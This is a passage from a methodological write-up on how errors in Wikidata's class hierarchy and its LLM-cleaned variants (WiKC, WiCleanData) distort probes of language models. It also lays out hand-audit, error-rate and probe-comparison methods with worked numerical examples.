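The difference is largest for the deepest classes. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that WiKC resolved many inconsistencies in the lower levels. But the two columns don't cover the same classes. WiKC has far fewer, and removing intermediate classes can change the depth of those that remain. Some of the improvement could therefore come from dropping obscure classes rather than correcting false links.

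### WiCleanData: three models vote

For WiCleanData, Peng and colleagues used three language models from different developers (Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B). They asked each model two yes-or-no questions about every link: whether the lower class is a subclass of the upper one, and whether the upper class is a subclass of the lower one.

| Lower is a subclass of upper | Upper is a subclass of lower | Interpretation | What the program does |
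|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The link is correct | Keeps it |
| Yes | Yes | The classes are equivalent | Merges them |
| No | Yes | The link is reversed | Cuts it, or merges the classes if a cut would disconnect one |
| No | No | The link is irrelevant | Cuts it, unless that would detach more than three classes |

An answer counts only if the model gives it a probability above 0.5, and the majority answer is used. The models classified the link from video work to video recording as irrelevant. Removing that link broke the chain from film to condition.

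The finished hierarchy has about 35,000 classes, compared with 4.2 million in Wikidata. Peng and colleagues first excluded scholarly articles and entities without English names, which left 50 million entities, and the hierarchy keeps nearly all of them. When the program removes a class for lacking a Wikipedia page, it moves the class's instances to the closest remaining ancestor.

Peng and colleagues tested both knowledge bases on tasks such as classifying entities and grouping them into clusters. They didn't estimate what share of the remaining class links are true. Higher is better for every measure below. "Known entities" are those that the knowledge base contains.

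| Task and measure | Wikidata, known entities | WiCleanData, known entities | Wikidata, all entities | WiCleanData, all entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.344 | 0.408 |
| Clustering, accuracy | 0.621 | 0.724 | 0.318 | 0.426 |
| Clustering, adjusted Rand index | 0.197 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Clustering, normalized mutual information | 0.229 | 0.115 | 0.154 | 0.147 |
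| Document similarity, combined correlation | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.116 | 0.228 |

For known entities, classification accuracy barely changed, while clustering improved on one measure but got much worse on the other two. Peng and colleagues call the clustering results slightly lower, although normalized mutual information, which measures how well the clusters match the correct groups, fell by half. They suggest that removing metaclasses made small clusters harder to detect.

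The improvements for all entities are harder to interpret, since WiCleanData is a subset of Wikidata and so adds no entities. These tasks also use facts other than class links, so their results are weak evidence about the accuracy of the hierarchy.

### Cleaning changes the questions

A probe may score higher on a cleaned hierarchy because the remaining classes are easier. WiKC and WiCleanData remove most of the deeper classes that have no Wikipedia page. Language models probably represent these classes less accurately because fewer people have written about them. Suppose a probe correctly answers 90% of the questions about well-known classes and 60% of those about obscure ones. If each group makes up half of the test, the probe scores 75%. Removing the obscure classes raises the score to 90%, even if every label was already correct.

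Some subjects disappear almost completely. YAGO 4.5 leaves out biochemical and medical classes, so it can't show how a probe would do on correct labels for genes and proteins, which account for most of Wikidata's double links. It also discards 2,861 of 29,826 classes of places. (Suchanek and colleagues give this as less than 1%, but it is nearly 10%.)

WiCleanData removes all but a few metaclasses, which avoids many conflicts of class order. But it also removes correct links, including those to "type of chemical entity". This would leave few examples for testing whether a model distinguishes a member of a class from a kind of class.

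Checking links one at a time also misses errors that arise when a class changes meaning along a chain, as in the chain from book to state. A researcher can look for these errors by asking people or language models to judge a statement that joins the two ends of a chain, such as "every book is a state".

### When one language model grades another

The cleaned labels also depend on what language models believe, so a model under test can gain points by sharing the cleaning models' mistakes.

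Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three models is wrong about 10% of links, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong about 2.8%. If they are always wrong about the same links, the vote is still wrong about 10%. Models trained on similar text probably fall in between.

The risk is greater when the models used to label the data are related to the models being tested. Sakata, Ito and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B, was one of the three models that voted on every link in WiCleanData. If researchers repeated the study with WiCleanData's labels, they could remove Qwen3-32B's vote and recompute the hierarchy, or have people check the links on which the three models disagreed.

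### A better hierarchy can give a lower probe score

None of the evaluations of these three hierarchies includes a probe of a language model's activations. Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*, using taxonomies of Amazon products, book genres and scientific fields. They had versions of the language model Claude rename, move, merge and add categories, then trained a smaller model, DistilBERT, to sort texts into the original or the revised categories.

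The revised taxonomies improved classification. Those from Claude Haiku raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.608 to 0.624. But DistilBERT's representations of the revised categories consistently scored lower on a test of whether they reflected the hierarchy.

This test, the Taxonomy Probing Metric, doesn't train a linear probe. It compares the embeddings of category names in two ways:

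- For each parent, it averages the embeddings of every group of children. The parent counts as correct if its own group's average is the most similar to it.
- For each child, it finds the most similar parent. This must be the true parent, and the child must not be too similar to any other parent.

The metric combines the two accuracies T and B as 2TB / (T + B), their harmonic mean.

The answer key determines what counts as "too similar", because each parent's cut-off is its similarity to its least similar child. Suppose fruit has similarities of 0.8 to apple and 0.7 to pear, so its cut-off is 0.7. Carrot has a similarity of 0.8 to vegetable and 0.5 to fruit, so it passes. If someone puts laptop under fruit, with a similarity of 0.2, the cut-off falls to 0.2. On the most natural reading of the rule, carrot now counts as wrong even though its own label is correct, because 0.5 is above the new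 cut-off, and the same false label can lower the score for many other correct labels.

Golde and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the added complexity of the revised taxonomies. The number of possible parents could also contribute, because a random guess is right 14% of the time with seven parents to choose from and 5% of the time with 20.

The comparison shows that a lower probe score doesn't necessarily mean a worse hierarchy or a less capable model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the answer key, because Golde and colleagues trained a separate model for each taxonomy. The study also included no human check of whether the revised taxonomies were more accurate.

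The classification gains may also come partly from clearer names. Claude Sonnet 3 renamed 397 of the 584 Amazon categories. When Golde and colleagues replaced the names in the original taxonomies with codes that gave only each category's position, average F1 fell from 0.608 to 0.542.

### Tests without an answer key

A study can also look for a hierarchy in the model itself and check whether that hierarchy behaves consistently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that process images. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept, such as tennis or tennis racket.

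For most of the autoencoders, they linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was. (The calculation gives more weight to cases where the specific feature is stronger.) They then tested the links on 500,000 other images for the two main image models. Among other things, they checked whether:

- the images that activate the parent are more varied than those that activate the child.
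- the children of one parent resemble one another.
- the parent is active whenever the child is, and at least as strongly.
- at least one child is usually active when the parent is.

With the image model CLIP, a standard autoencoder produced links among 2,120 of its 6,144 features. Parent features were usually more general than their children, but their activation strengths often didn't match, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. For example, a "tennis racket" feature could be strongly active while the "tennis" feature was only weakly active.

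Using several tests made it easier to detect meaningless structures. One autoencoder had a hierarchy built into its design, so its parent and child features were reliably active together. But the children were usually more general than their parents, and many didn't correspond to a clear concept. Checking only whether the features were active together would have missed this.

Errors in Wikidata can't affect such tests, but the tests can't show whether the model's hierarchy is correct. One autoencoder placed angels under birds, probably because both have wings. It also had a feature that grouped swimming pools with billiards, apparently because English uses "pool" for both.

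Grandien and colleagues also applied the first test to ImageNet, a collection of images with a human-made hierarchy. The parent was more varied than the child in 94% of links. This supports the measure, but is partly expected if a parent class contains its children's images plus others. A false superclass could pass the test for the same reason. If "condition" contains every film and many unrelated things, it will probably be more varied than "film".

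These methods would need adapting for language models. They could show that a model has some consistent hierarchy when a Wikidata-based probe finds none, which would be a reason to check the labels more closely.

### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct way to separate label errors from model failures is to have people check some of the labels. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher trains a probe on Wikidata's ancestor labels and tests it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether *Casablanca* falls under "condition". The probe scores 82%.

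The researcher should first save one dump of Wikidata and use it throughout. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, by Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, reports that Wikidata had received about 2 billion edits by July 2025 and that a change to the class hierarchy can fix many violations at once. A single edit between two downloads could therefore change hundreds of labels. The study should report the dump's date and the rules for what counts as a class.

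Next, the researcher draws 400 of the 10,000 labels at random. Two people check each one without seeing the probe's answer, and a third settles disagreements. They should distinguish false labels from two other problems, which an audit in *OntoKG* illustrates. It used Wikidata's types to check two sets of labels for names in news articles. In 84 cases, the two sets agreed with each other but not with Wikidata:

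- In 30 cases, the name had the wrong Wikidata item. For example, the cricketer John Crawley had a link to the town of Crawley.
- The other 54 depended on definitions, such as whether a central bank is an organization or a place.

In a hierarchy test, the researcher should correct or remove questions that use the wrong item. It is best to report the score both with and without questions whose answers depend on a definition.

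Suppose that the checkers find 48 false labels and neither of the other problems. The estimated error rate is 48/400 = 12%. The usual 95% interval is:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 0.12 ± 0.032

The error rate for the full test is therefore probably between 8.8% and 15.2%, and the score ceiling between 84.8% and 91.2%. These ranges are valid even if the errors cluster, because the checkers drew individual labels at random from the whole test. They don't apply to Wikidata as a whole or to a test with different classes.

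The probe's 82% accuracy is below this range, so label errors can't explain all of its mistakes. If the probe's mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, its true accuracy would be (0.82 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12) ≈ 92%. But that assumption may be false, so the researcher should rescore the probe on the 400 corrected labels.

### The same score, two explanations

Two probes that both match 82% of Wikidata's labels can have very different results on the corrected ones:

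| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 352 true labels | 324 | 288 |
| Matches among the 48 false labels | 4 | 40 |
| Score on Wikidata's labels | 328/400 = 82% | 328/400 = 82% |
| Correct answers to questions with false labels | 44 | 8 |
| Score on corrected labels | 368/400 = 92% | 296/400 = 74% |

Label errors lowered probe A's measured score by ten points and raised probe B's by eight because probe B usually gave the same wrong answer as Wikidata. The 95% intervals for the corrected scores are about 89–95% for probe A and 70–78% for probe B, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the probes.

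Label errors could still explain probe B's low score, because the researcher trained it on Wikidata labels too. To test this, the researcher traces each false label to the link that caused it. Suppose that five links caused 40 of the 48 false labels. Removing those links from the dump and recomputing the ancestors would correct about 1,000 of the estimated 1,200 false labels in the full test, as well as the training labels that depend on the same links.

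The researcher then retrains the probe on the repaired labels, leaving out the 400 corrected items, and tests it on those items again. If the score rises from 74% to about 90%, the false training labels were the main problem. If it stays near 74%, the model or the type of probe is more likely the cause.

When a linear probe fails, asking the model the same questions in words can help explain why. If the model answers correctly, it has the knowledge, but the probe can't extract it from that layer. The researcher could then try other layers or use a small neural network as the probe. If the model also answers incorrectly, it probably hasn't learned the relation or has learned the same mistake as Wikidata.

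### Adding errors on purpose

The researcher can also add errors to the repaired labels and see how the score changes. For random errors in the test labels, the researcher can calculate the change without an experiment. With a true accuracy of 92% and an added error rate d, the expected score is 0.92 − 0.84d. At the estimated error rate of 12%, the expected score is 82%, the same as probe A's original score, so random errors are enough to explain the ten-point loss.

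For probe B, the same calculation gives 0.74 − 0.48 × 0.12 = 68%, below the 82% it scored. This is further evidence that its mistakes are correlated with Wikidata's.

Experiments are more useful for training labels, where the effect of errors depends on the probe and the data. The researcher could make 5%, 10% and 20% of these labels false, retrain the probe several times at each level, and test it on correct labels. Each level should have two versions, one that flips labels at random and one that adds false links high in the hierarchy so that whole groups become wrong together. If clustered errors lower the score much more than random ones, the overall error rate is not enough to predict the damage.

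### Comparing the original and cleaned hierarchies

A comparison of raw and cleaned labels should use the same model, layer, probe settings and items. It should count only questions about classes that appear in both hierarchies, because removing a class during cleaning doesn't make "no" the correct answer to a question about it.

The repository *WiKC*, by peng-yiwen, provides most of the materials for such a study. It contains the hierarchy after each cleaning step and a file that matches WiKC's classes to Wikidata's. A researcher could run the same probe on each version of the hierarchy to see whether cutting links or merging classes affected the score more.

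Suppose the labels from the raw and cleaned hierarchies differ on 900 of the 10,000 questions. The probe's answer matches the cleaned label for 700 of these and the raw label for 200. Switching to the cleaned labels then raises its score by (700 − 200) / 10,000 = 5 percentage points, from 82% to 87%.

This increase alone doesn't show that the cleaned labels are better. People could check 100 of the 900 questions. If the cleaned label is right in 90 of them, most of the increase probably comes from corrected errors. If it is right in only 50, the cleaned labels are no more accurate on these questions than the raw ones, and the probe may make the same mistakes as the cleaning models.

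The researcher should also retrain the probe on the cleaned labels and test both the original and retrained probes on the hand-checked sample. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same probe scores higher on corrected test labels | False test labels lowered its score |
| The same probe scores lower on corrected test labels | It was getting credit for matching false labels |
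| The score on corrected labels rises after retraining on repaired ones | False training labels had misled the probe |
| The score stays low after retraining, but the model answers correctly in words | The probe can't read the information from that layer |
| The score stays low after retraining, and the model's own answers are wrong | The model hasn't learned the relation |
| The score rises with a cleaned hierarchy, but not on the questions that both hierarchies share | The cleaned test has easier questions |
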